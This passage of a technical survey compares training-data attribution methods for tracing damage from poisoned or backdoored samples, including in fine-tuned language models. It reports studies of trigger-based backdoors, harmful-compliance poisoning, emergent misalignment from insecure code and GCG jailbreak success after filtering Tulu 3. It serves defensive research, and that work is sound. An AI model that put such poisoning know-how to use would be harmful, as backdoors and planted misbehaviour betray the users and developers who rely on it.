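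Counts of forgetting events can show that poisoning samples differ in their effect. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) recorded these events while an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 learned a backdoor. The classifier never forgot 66.1% of the poisoning samples, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. Removing up to 40% of the poisoning samples, starting with the least forgotten, barely changed the attack success rate, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it from the start.

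A poisoning sample that the model never forgets can still do damage. As removal rose from 40% to 60%, the attack success rate fell, even though the model had never forgotten any of the removed samples. Those samples seem to have been partly interchangeable, so the backdoor could survive the loss of many of them but not all. The forgetting count is zero for two thirds of the poison set, so it can't rank those samples against each other. A sample's count also depends on the rest of the poison set. When Xia and colleagues added more poisoning samples, the number that the classifier forgot more than once stayed about the same, probably because a larger poison set makes the trigger easier to learn.

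### Gradients of internal representations

One can differentiate the loss with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. This gradient describes how the model's internal state would have to change to make the training answer more likely. It has a few thousand numbers per token, rather than one for every parameter.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, base a score called RepT on this. For each sample they take the activations $H$ at the last token of the prompt and the gradient $g$ with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, both from one layer, and join them into a single list:

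$$h(z)=\big[H_{\text{last}}(z),\;g_{\text{first}}(z)\big],\qquad \text{score}(z,z')=\cos\big(h(z),h(z')\big)$$

They usually choose the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it.

They tested it on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on about 5,000 instruction samples, of which 5% were poisoned. In one experiment, the 250 poisoning samples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In the other, they contained a trigger that changed the sentiment of the answer. The poisoned models showed the intended behaviour in at least 99% of tests. For each bad answer, the researchers ranked all the training samples and counted how many of the top 100 were poisoned. The table gives the range across the three models; a random ranking would score 5%. LESS is a cosine score that uses parameter gradients adjusted for the training algorithm.

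| Score | Harmful samples in the top 100 | Backdoor samples in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 6–23% | 3–5% |
| TracIn | 11–27% | 5–7% |
| LESS | 43–56% | 5–10% |
| RepT | 98–100% | 100% |

Part of the explanation is that dot products favour short answers, whatever they contain. An answer's gradient is an average over its tokens, so short answers tend to have larger gradients. LESS corrects for this, which helped with the harmful samples but hardly at all with the backdoor, where the clean and poisoned samples were very similar. Parameter gradients did better when the planted samples taught a false fact, that the symbol for silver is Na. TracIn's top 100 then contained 37–46% of the 100 planted samples, while RepT's contained at least 94%.

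These results are impressive for tracing, but a method can do well on this test by finding samples that resemble the triggered prompt. Every planted sample counts as a correct answer, so RepT would score perfectly by finding them all, even if half had no effect on the model. Half of RepT's input is the activations, which would be similar for two prompts with the same trigger whatever the model learned from either. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which some training samples contain the trigger but are harmless, and a good score has to rank the harmful ones above them. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not include harmless samples with the trigger.

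Other comparisons are less favourable to both kinds of score. In *Traceprop*, Nautival (2026) found that gradient attribution did no better on planted backdoors and mislabelled samples than gradient length or simple similarity of activations. But similarity of activations did badly throughout Yu and colleagues' tests with made-up facts, where word matching worked well. The best score seems to depend on what the planted samples share with the test question.

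### Shared format and shared content

Similarity between parameter gradients may reflect the form of an answer more than its meaning. To separate the two, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients in eight language models. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different types of format had a similarity of about zero.

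An investigator who traces a harmful answer written as a numbered list might therefore find training samples that are numbered lists. This result may be correct, since training on lists does make a model write lists. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that data in a matching format often improves benchmark results. But the loss on a single harmful answer depends on both its format and its harmful content, so a sample can lower that loss by teaching either. A better outcome function would compare the harmful answer with a harmless one in the same format, so that the effect of the format largely cancels out.

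### Insecure code and SafeTulu

Emergent misalignment is a harder case for a resemblance score, because the training samples are code and the harmful answers are not. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested it on two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. It compresses each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix and approximates that matrix by two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$. The similarity of two samples is

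$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\text{layers}}\big(u(z)\cdot u(z')\big)\big(v(z)\cdot v(z')\big)$$

This approximates the dot product of the two gradients, without the Hessian correction.

The researchers collected each model's clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by their average similarity to those answers. The AUC is the probability that a random insecure sample scores above a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. In the same models before fine-tuning on insecure code, it was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral.

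Insecure code is therefore linked to harmful answers such as advice to rob a bank, and the link is strong in one of the two models. But a screener could not have relied on this link, because it was weak or absent until the model had become misaligned. The link also depends on whose answers serve as the target. When the Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC dropped to 0.247, meaning that secure code usually ranked higher than insecure code. The AUC also treats all the insecure samples alike, so it does not show which of them did the most damage.

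Reddy and colleagues then filtered Tulu 3, a full post-training dataset of 939,343 samples. They used a small Qwen model to compare every sample with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. This took about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% of samples with the highest scores and called the rest SafeTulu. They then trained four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, and attacked each with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

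| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

General ability stayed about the same on most benchmarks. Because the researchers retrained the models, the result is evidence of damage and not only of resemblance, but it applies to about 188,000 samples together. They used the score only to rank samples, and did not try to predict how removing a given sample would change the loss.

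Removing the samples whose content the judge flagged as unsafe helped much less. This fits an earlier finding that damaging samples can look harmless. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned a chat model on 100 ordinary instruction samples whose gradients or activations were similar to those of known harmful data. The model then complied with 71% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random samples. None of the selected samples contained harmful content, and many were lists or mathematics questions.

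The samples removed to make SafeTulu also look innocent. In one mathematics subset, samples containing a failed code run were 1.7 times as common among those removed as among those kept. Simple requests to write a Python function were also over-represented among the samples removed from another subset. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct examples may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. Length alone does not explain the pattern, since the removed samples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven major subsets. Nobody has yet removed only the samples with failed code runs and retrained the model.

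It is hard to see how some of the removed samples would damage the model. The filter removed about 40% of two subsets that deal with dangerous requests, twice the overall rate, and one of the removed samples is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. The refusal could conceivably do harm indirectly, but it more likely scored highly because it shares a subject with the unsafe answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 30.3% of the time with 20% of the data removed and 39.0% with 40% removed, slightly more often than with no filtering. Removing the second 20% made the model less safe even though those samples had higher scores than all the data that remained.

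## Damage that several samples do together

Suppose a training set contains two poisoning samples, and either one is enough to install a backdoor. If the developer retrains without one of them, the other still installs the backdoor. Each sample therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the two together caused all the damage, a problem known as masking.

Now suppose the backdoor appears only when the model trains on both samples, which makes them complementary. Removing either one eliminates the backdoor, so each has a leave-one-out effect equal to the whole damage, and the two effects add up to twice the actual damage.

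Both problems can affect the same poison set. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an artificial example in which the outcome is 1 if at least two of three particular samples are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing one sample when all three are present changes nothing, and neither does adding one to the clean data. Something similar may have happened when Souly and colleagues planted documents in pretraining data, since 100 documents produced no backdoor and 250 did. If the model needed about 200, each of the 250 would look harmless whether a developer removed it from the full set or added it to clean data.

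Write $D(G)$ for the damage from adding a group of samples $G$ to the clean data. The interaction between two samples $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b)=D(\{a,b\})-D(\{a\})-D(\{b\})$$

If the total damage from two samples is 1, their interaction is −1 when either sample alone would cause all of it, and +1 when neither would cause any without the other. Additivity is the assumption that the interaction is zero for every pair and that larger groups have no interactions of their own.

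### A second copy of the same sample

In the regression example, one copy of the poisoning sample $(4,-4)$ lowered the slope from 1 to −0.067. Adding a second copy to the same three clean points gives

$$b=\frac{14-16-16}{14+16+16}=-\frac{18}{46}\approx-0.391$$

If we measure damage as the fall in the slope, the two copies together cause damage of 1.391. There are at least three reasonable answers to the question of how much of this one copy causes.

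| Measure | Damage per copy | Sum for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Added alone to the clean points | 1.067 | 2.133 |
| Shapley value | 0.696 | 1.391 |
| Removed while the other copy stays | 0.325 | 0.649 |

A developer who plans to delete only one copy needs 0.325, because the slope will recover by that amount. One copy would have shifted the slope by 1.067 if the other had never existed, so that figure suits someone who wants to know how dangerous the sample is. The Shapley value, 0.696, is the average of these two figures. It divides the total damage between the copies, equally here because they are identical.

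The choice matters if the copies came from two suppliers. Each could truthfully say that the slope would have been only 0.325 higher without their sample, but these two amounts add up to less than half of the damage.

With a coarser outcome function that records only whether the slope is negative, this example becomes the thought experiment. One copy is enough to make the slope negative, so each copy does damage of 1 when added alone, 0 when removed while the other stays, and ½ by Shapley value.

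Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive a general formula for this kind of masking in linear regression. If a training set contains $c$ identical copies of a sample, each with leverage $h$, then for any outcome that is a linear function of the coefficients,

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

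This ratio is always larger than $c$, the value additivity would give, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. In the example, $h$ is $16/46$ and the ratio is 4.29, which matches 1.391 divided by 0.325.

Masking can make a more damaging poison set look milder when samples are removed one at a time. Moving both copies from $(4,-4)$ to $(40,-40)$ raises the total damage from 1.391 to 1.991 but lowers the effect of removing one copy from 0.325 to 0.009, because a single copy is now enough to hold the slope near −1.

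The direction of this error depends on the starting point. In the table, adding up the effects of copies added alone gives 2.133, which is too much, and adding up the effects of removal gives 0.649, which is too little. Additive scores can therefore over-count near-duplicates, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) warns, or under-count them, as in the formula of Hu and colleagues.

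Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, in which removing two samples that each look harmful on their own changes the outcome less than removing just one of them. They prove that, because of such interactions, picking the samples with the largest individual effects can miss the most influential group, even in linear regression with exact individual effects.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. With the outcome function $\phi$, the training procedure $A$ and a training set $T$ of $n$ samples, it is

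$$D_{\text{Shap}}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq T\setminus\{z\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big[\phi\big(A(S\cup\{z\})\big)-\phi\big(A(S)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is the damage from adding $z$ to a subset $S$ of the other samples. The weights make every subset size count equally, which is the same as averaging the damage from adding $z$ over all the orders in which the samples could be added. The two-copy calculation treats the three clean points as always present, so only two orders remain. A copy does 1.067 of damage if it is added first and 0.325 if it is added second.

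Ghorbani and Zou argue for the formula from three conditions. A sample that never changes the outcome should get zero, samples with identical effects should get the same value, and if the outcome is a sum of several scores, a sample's value should be the sum of its values for each score. The leave-one-out effect also satisfies these conditions, so they don't single out the Shapley value. A fourth condition, efficiency, distinguishes it by requiring the values of all the samples to add up to the total effect.

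An investigator dividing blame wants efficiency, but the Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of retraining. In the thought experiment, each sample gets ½ whether either one is enough to install the backdoor or the model needs both. A defender would have to remove both samples in the first case but only one in the second, and can't tell from the Shapley value which case applies. The interaction $I$ does distinguish the two cases, because its sign differs between them.

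According to the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, each of 50 similar poisoning samples among 10,000 has a Shapley value of 1.7 percentage points of attack success when the clean data is always present. This is about 25 times the sample's leave-one-out effect.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, which is $2^n$ models for $n$ samples. Ghorbani and Zou instead draw random orders, add the samples one at a time and retrain after each addition, stopping once the model performs almost as well as it does on the full data. One order can still take thousands of training runs, and a reliable estimate requires averaging over many orders.

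They tested the result on three datasets with mislabelled samples. Inspecting samples in order from lowest value to highest found the wrong labels early in every case. Leave-one-out scores did reasonably well for logistic regression but were about as good as random inspection for the other two models. This is good evidence for ranking samples by Shapley value. The size of a Shapley value is harder to interpret, because half the weight falls on training sets less than half as large as the real one, and nobody intends to deploy a model trained on those.

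### Averaging over random subsets

Lin and colleagues generalise the Shapley value by letting the analyst choose which subset sizes count. Their average marginal effect, or AME, first draws a probability $p$ from some distribution $\mathcal{P}$, then includes each of the other samples with probability $p$:

$$\text{AME}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\phi\big(A(S\cup\{z\})\big)-\phi\big(A(S)\big)\Big]$$

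If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, this equals the Shapley value. If $p$ is always 1, it is the leave-one-out effect. For the two copies of $(4,-4)$, with the clean points kept in throughout and $p$ fixed, the AME of one copy is

$$1.067\,(1-p)+0.325\,p$$

So the three figures in the table differ only in how likely the other copy is to be present. With other values of $\mathcal{P}$, the AMEs generally don't add up to the total damage.

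A separate experiment for every sample would be far too slow. Lin and colleagues therefore train models on many random subsets, record the outcome for each and estimate all the AMEs together with a lasso regression, which sets most small coefficients to zero. If only $k$ of the $n$ samples matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to $k\log n$. The best earlier approximation of the Shapley value needed a number of models proportional to $n\log\log n$.

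They compared the AME with influence functions and leave-one-out retraining on 49,970 images from CIFAR-10, of which 20 were poisoned with a small red square and a wrong label. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the 190 images with the highest influence scores. To check whether inaccurate estimates explained this, they retrained the model 39 times, each time leaving out a different image, and covered all 20 poisoned images. Many of the poisoned images had effects nearly as low as those of clean images, so a more accurate influence function would not have found them either.

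Because they retrained only once per image, some of the small effects could be training noise. Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of masking. They trained models on random subsets of a training set containing 50 poisoned images and measured how strongly each model favoured the poisoner's answer on a test image. The score rose from zero to one somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data and stayed there with larger subsets. About 25 poisoned images were therefore as effective as 50, so removing one from the full set could hardly matter.

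The AME did much better at finding the 20 poisoned images. It found 58.8% of them on average, and 95.3% of the images it selected were poisoned. This took roughly 2,500 models, whereas leaving out each image in turn would have taken 49,970. The AME could also separate attacks, which is useful to an investigator tracing a particular error. When three different triggers were present, with 20 poisoned images each, at least 96% of the images it selected for a given error belonged to the attack that caused that error.

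The results depended heavily on the choice of $p$. In a test with handwritten digits from 3,578 contributors, 10 of them poisoned, the method found 78.9% of the poisoned contributors with four values of $p$ and 7.8% with only $p=0.5$. The best value also differed between errors within the same dataset. A sample's effect is visible only in subsets that contain about as much poison as the attack needs to start working, and nobody knows that amount in advance.

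### Datamodels

A datamodel also comes from training on random subsets, but its purpose is to predict the outcome for a subset that nobody has trained on. The usual version is linear:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(A(S'))\big]\approx w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i\in S']$$

The weight $w_i$ measures the damage from sample $i$. If the subsets include each sample with a fixed probability $p$, this weight is the AME for that $p$. In the two-copy example with $p=0.5$, both weights are 0.696. The datamodel then predicts damage of 1.577 with both copies present, but the true damage is 1.391. With neither copy present, it predicts 0.186, but the true damage is 0.

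*Datamodels* (2022) reports that linear predictions matched the average outputs of CIFAR-10 models almost perfectly on new random subsets of the training data. The samples could still interact strongly, because random subsets are all rather alike. If a training set contains 50 poisoning samples, a random half of it will nearly always contain between 15 and 35 of them. A linear prediction can fit the outcome over that range and still be badly wrong about what happens when all 50 are removed.

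Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, use datamodel weights to look for a whole poison set. They argue that without further assumptions, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. For example, a few training images of a rare dog breed also strongly affect how the model classifies similar images. They therefore assume that the trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature, where a feature's strength is how much adding one more training image with that feature changes the model's output on other images that have it.

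For each training image $z$, they fit a datamodel of the output on that image, with a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every training image $i$. They can then estimate the strength of any group $G$:

$$\text{strength}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i\notin G}w_{z,i}\right]$$

A group of images is strong if its members affect each other much more than other images affect them. Checking every group is impossible, so the method runs many approximate searches and scores each image by how often it turns up in a strong group.

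They tested this in eight settings on CIFAR-10, with between 1.5% and 10% of the images poisoned. Some attacks changed the labels and others left them correct. Each setting required 100,000 models. The AUC of the scores ranged from 0.744 to 0.955.

Detection initially failed in one setting because the larger poison set caused masking. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the output no longer changed as that number varied, so the datamodels had no effect to measure. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of the true poison set to check its estimated strength, the AUC was only 0.609. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data raised the AUC to 0.993.

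They then removed the images with the highest scores, usually a tenth of the dataset, and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 11% and 76% to at least 83% in every setting, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points. In the setting with an AUC of 0.744, the backdoor largely disappeared even though some poisoned images must have stayed in the data, since removing all of them would imply a much higher AUC. The remaining poisoned images did little damage without the others, but a few more like them might have been enough to restore the backdoor.

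### Precision loss and additivity loss

A set's predicted damage can be wrong because the individual scores are inaccurate, or because adding them up is a mistake. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, call these errors precision loss and additivity loss. Their formula for the attack success rate of a poison set $S$ amounts to

$$\text{success rate}(S)=w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}b_{ij}+\cdots$$

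The first sum adds up the individual effects of the samples in the set, and the second adds an interaction $b_{ij}$ for each pair. A negative $b_{ij}$ means the two samples are partly redundant, and a positive one means they are complementary. Precision loss comes from errors in the individual scores, while additivity loss comes from leaving out $b_{ij}$ and the terms for larger groups. Better influence functions can reduce precision loss but don't affect additivity loss.

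Both errors appear in the two-copy example. The influence function estimates the effect of removing one copy as 0.212, so it predicts 0.423 for removing both. The true effect is 1.391. Correcting for leverage makes the individual effects exact and raises the prediction to 0.649, which removes a precision loss of 0.226. The remaining error is an additivity loss of 0.742, more than three times the precision loss.

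Muhamed and colleagues measured how much this matters in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 200 clean samples and four poisoning samples meant to make it refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger phrase. They ranked candidates for the poison set by how well each one worked as the only poisoning sample. The table compares three poison sets of the same size.

| Poison set | Attack success rate |
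|---|---|
| Four copies of the strongest single sample | 0% |
| The four strongest single samples | 49% |
| Four samples chosen for their joint effect | 76% |

The ranking came from actual fine-tuning runs, so inaccurate influence estimates do not explain the gap between 49% and 76%. The copies are even clearer evidence that damage is not additive. If it were, four copies of the best sample would be the best possible set, but they did no measurable damage.

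The jointly chosen set also had a threshold. Its success rate was 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with all four. Removing the fourth sample would undo 43 percentage points of damage, although the first two together did none by this measure. If the model never refuses such requests without the poison set, the four Shapley values average 19 percentage points. The researchers also recorded the loss on the poisoner's answer, which differed between sets that all had a 0% success rate.

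In three backdoor settings, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisoning samples fixed, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which samples were in the set. An evaluator who divides the damage from one randomly chosen poison set by the number of samples could therefore badly misjudge the harm another sample might do. The exact figures also depend on the training settings. With twice as much clean data and the same poison sets, the success rate fell to 0% with full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data, but reached 71% in some runs with ordinary small batches.

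### Estimating the interactions

One remedy is to add the missing interactions to the influence function. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the usual estimate of how the parameters move but take account of the curvature of the outcome function. In terms of damage, their estimate for a group $G$ is

$$D(G)\approx\sum_{i\in G}D_{\text{IF}}(z_i)-\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in G}u_i^\top H_\phi\,u_j,\qquad u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

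Here $H_\phi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome function. The second sum has one term for each pair of samples, and that term is large if both samples push the parameters in directions that affect the outcome similarly.

They compared the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image classifier. They deliberately chose groups of similar samples, where adding up scores works worst. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than that of the ordinary sum. Basu, You and Feizi proposed an earlier correction in 2020, which concerns how the parameters move. It was unstable in these tests.

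The new correction can't fix the two-copy example, though. If the outcome is the slope, the correction is zero because the outcome function has no curvature. If the outcome is the squared error at the test point $(2,2)$, the true damage from both copies is 7.74. The ordinary influence function gives 4.71, and the correction lowers this to 4.00, which is further from the truth. The error comes from how far the parameters move, since the two copies contribute 32 of the 46 units of curvature. In a large dataset where the group has little leverage, that error would be much smaller and the correction more useful.

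Another remedy is to include interactions in the datamodel. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the training set includes sample $i$ and 0 if it does not. If any one sample in a group $G$ is enough to cause the damage, the outcome is $1-\prod_{i\in G}(1-m_i)$, and if the damage requires all of them, it is $\prod_{i\in G}m_i$. A linear datamodel can't represent either outcome. Listing every interaction is hardly practical because 6,000 samples form almost 18 million pairs, before counting larger groups. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the prediction from a small number of products like these, each of which can involve many samples.

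They tested this on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, designed so that some groups were interchangeable and others were useful only together. After training on 1,024 subsets, they predicted the outcome for unseen subsets and the effect of removing every group that taught one necessary fact.

| Datamodel | Error on unseen subsets | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
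| Sparse polynomial, up to three groups per term | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Tensor network (best version) | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The polynomial predicted the outcomes for unseen subsets much better than the linear datamodel did, but its error for joint removal was more than twice as large. A model that predicts well for random subsets may therefore still predict badly for the removal of a whole poison set. The tensor network's advantage was smaller in a fine-tuning task that Heidari and colleagues had not built around these interactions. There it explained 67% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 58% for the linear datamodel. All of these tests used groups of data, and fitting such a model to thousands of individual samples would take far more training runs.

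An investigator can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring damage per supplier instead of per sample. If one supplier sent both copies of $(4,-4)$, removing everything it sent would recover the full 1.391 without dividing it between the copies. Lin and colleagues did this with ImageNet, grouping about 1.2 million photographs into 5,025 sources by web address and poisoning five of them. Using the AME with 739 models, they found 78% of the poisoned sources on average and selected no clean ones. But if two suppliers had copied the same bad sample from a website, each would still mask the other's damage.

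## How the measures are tested and why they disagree

Influence functions, TracIn and estimated Shapley values can each rank a different sample highest in the same training set. Researchers test these scores by comparing them with the effects of removing single samples, checking whether they find planted poisons, removing the top-ranked samples and retraining, or repeating the calculation with another seed or model. A score can do well on one test and badly on another, and only the comparison with single removals directly measures the damage one sample does.

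### Removing one sample at a time

*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed form of influence function for large models, includes an unusually careful test of this kind. The researchers took 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and picked 50 at random before computing any scores. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, and repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the same batches, except that removing a passage left one batch with seven passages instead of eight. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects averaged 0.40 over 487 test passages.

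The 50 passages were chosen at random, so the result applies to ordinary samples as well as extreme ones. The agreement is modest, but some noise remains in the measured effects after 50 seeds and lowers the correlation. Few developers could train a large model thousands of times to check 50 samples. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions, *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal from single samples as extremely weak compared with the noise, and adds a test based on subsets of 4,096 samples.

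### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test with subsets comes from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. They draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same share of the samples, often half. They train a model on each subset and record the outcome. If $\tau_i$ is the score of sample $i$, the prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between outcomes and predictions, averaged over many test inputs:

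$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{\phi(A(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the scores put all the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. Zhu and Cangelosi obtained values between 0.43 and 0.50 for influence functions on four image tasks. For GPT-2, *LoRIF* reports 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.06 for plain gradient dot products and 0.01 for activation similarity.

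The LDS is a rank correlation, so, as Heidari and colleagues point out, it does not measure whether predicted changes have the correct magnitude. The regression example shows this. With three clean points and one poisoning sample, there are six ways to choose half the data. Measured as the fall in slope below 1, the damage is 0 for the three clean pairs, and 1.28, 1.60 and 1.88 for the pairs that include the poisoning sample. The influence estimates and the exact leave-one-out effects both get an LDS of 0.94, even though the influence estimate for the poisoning sample is less than half its exact effect. Multiplying every score by ten would also leave the LDS unchanged.

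A good LDS is also weak evidence that the score for any particular sample in a large training set is accurate. If a subset contains 3,000 samples, its prediction is the sum of 3,000 scores, so one badly wrong score hardly affects it unless that sample's true effect is very large. The test also assumes additivity, so it can miss failures that appear only when a whole poison set is removed.

Training noise pushes the LDS towards zero. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise to subset effects that Vary and colleagues measured, and each outcome is an average over $R$ seeds, then for an ordinary correlation,

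$$\text{observed correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The rank correlation behaves similarly, so published figures based on different numbers of seeds are not comparable. Vary and colleagues run as few as two seeds per subset, estimate the noise from the differences between those runs, and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer training runs. The saving matters because *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), for example, used 100 subsets and had to train on each under several seeds.

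### Finding planted samples

Another approach is to plant poisoning samples and see whether a measure ranks them near the top. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommended this instead of leave-one-out because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* poisoned 1% of an image dataset, 50 images per class, and the backdoor worked almost every time. The paper's score recovered nearly all the relevant images, much as RepT did in the language models of Li and colleagues, while influence-based scores did poorly.

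But recovery tests only check whether a score ranks planted samples above clean ones. A score could do that perfectly and still rank the planted samples in reverse order of damage.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed from the training data every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern, or that linked the two names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained small language models with and without these sentences. To make sure the sentences had mattered, they kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the other model got wrong. Then they looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each question. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts.

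Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. A recovery test would mark most of these as errors, though some may have contributed. The planted set may not be the whole cause either, since removing the sentences about each fact lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame" and unfair compensation. An investigator who finds a supplier's sample at the top of a list should retrain without it before accusing the supplier.

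### Removing the top-ranked samples

If the top-ranked samples cause a behaviour, a model trained without them should show less of it. In a test on 232,585 passages, *LoRIF* reports that removing the 128 passages with the highest scores for a test passage raised the test passage's perplexity by 0.87, and removing the highest-scoring quarter raised it by 13.1. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it by 4.2. Removing data also reduces the number of training steps, so a fair comparison needs a random removal of the same size.

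Tests that change the model can reveal when a score only finds similar text. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the same researchers compared similarity of activations with LoGRA, an earlier gradient-based method. A language-model judge rated the samples retrieved by similarity as more relevant, at 2.83 out of 5 against 2.49 for LoGRA's. But one extra training step on those samples raised the probability of the model's answer only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's. The training-step test somewhat favours gradient methods, because they are designed to estimate the effect of a small training step.

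### Unequal influence among bad samples

Paulo and colleagues applied the removal test to emergent misalignment. They used Wang and colleagues' datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education, training on 5,900 of the 6,000 samples in each. In most experiments they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, for one pass through the data. Another language model graded ten answers to each of 44 questions on a scale from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned.

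They estimated influence with EK-FAC. Their outcome function weighted each of the misaligned model's answers according to how its grade differed from the average for the same question. Features common to good and bad answers, such as being in English, should then largely cancel out. For comparison, they ranked the samples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. They retrained 12 times for each condition, using four initialisations and three data orders. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

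| Removed from the training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | Little change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | 47% |

Repeating some of the remaining samples to give every model the same number of training steps made almost no difference. The scores also don't seem to depend heavily on the particular test questions, since scores computed from half the questions worked about as well on the full set.

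This is good evidence that the bad samples differ in their effects, but it concerns groups of samples. A fifth of the data is 1,180 samples, so if their effects added up, a fall of 5 points would average about 0.004 points per sample, far too little to measure by removing one.

A ranking could be right at the extremes but arbitrary in the middle. To check this, Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal bins and trained separate models on each bin. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. The rate tended to fall across the whole ranking, though not at every step.

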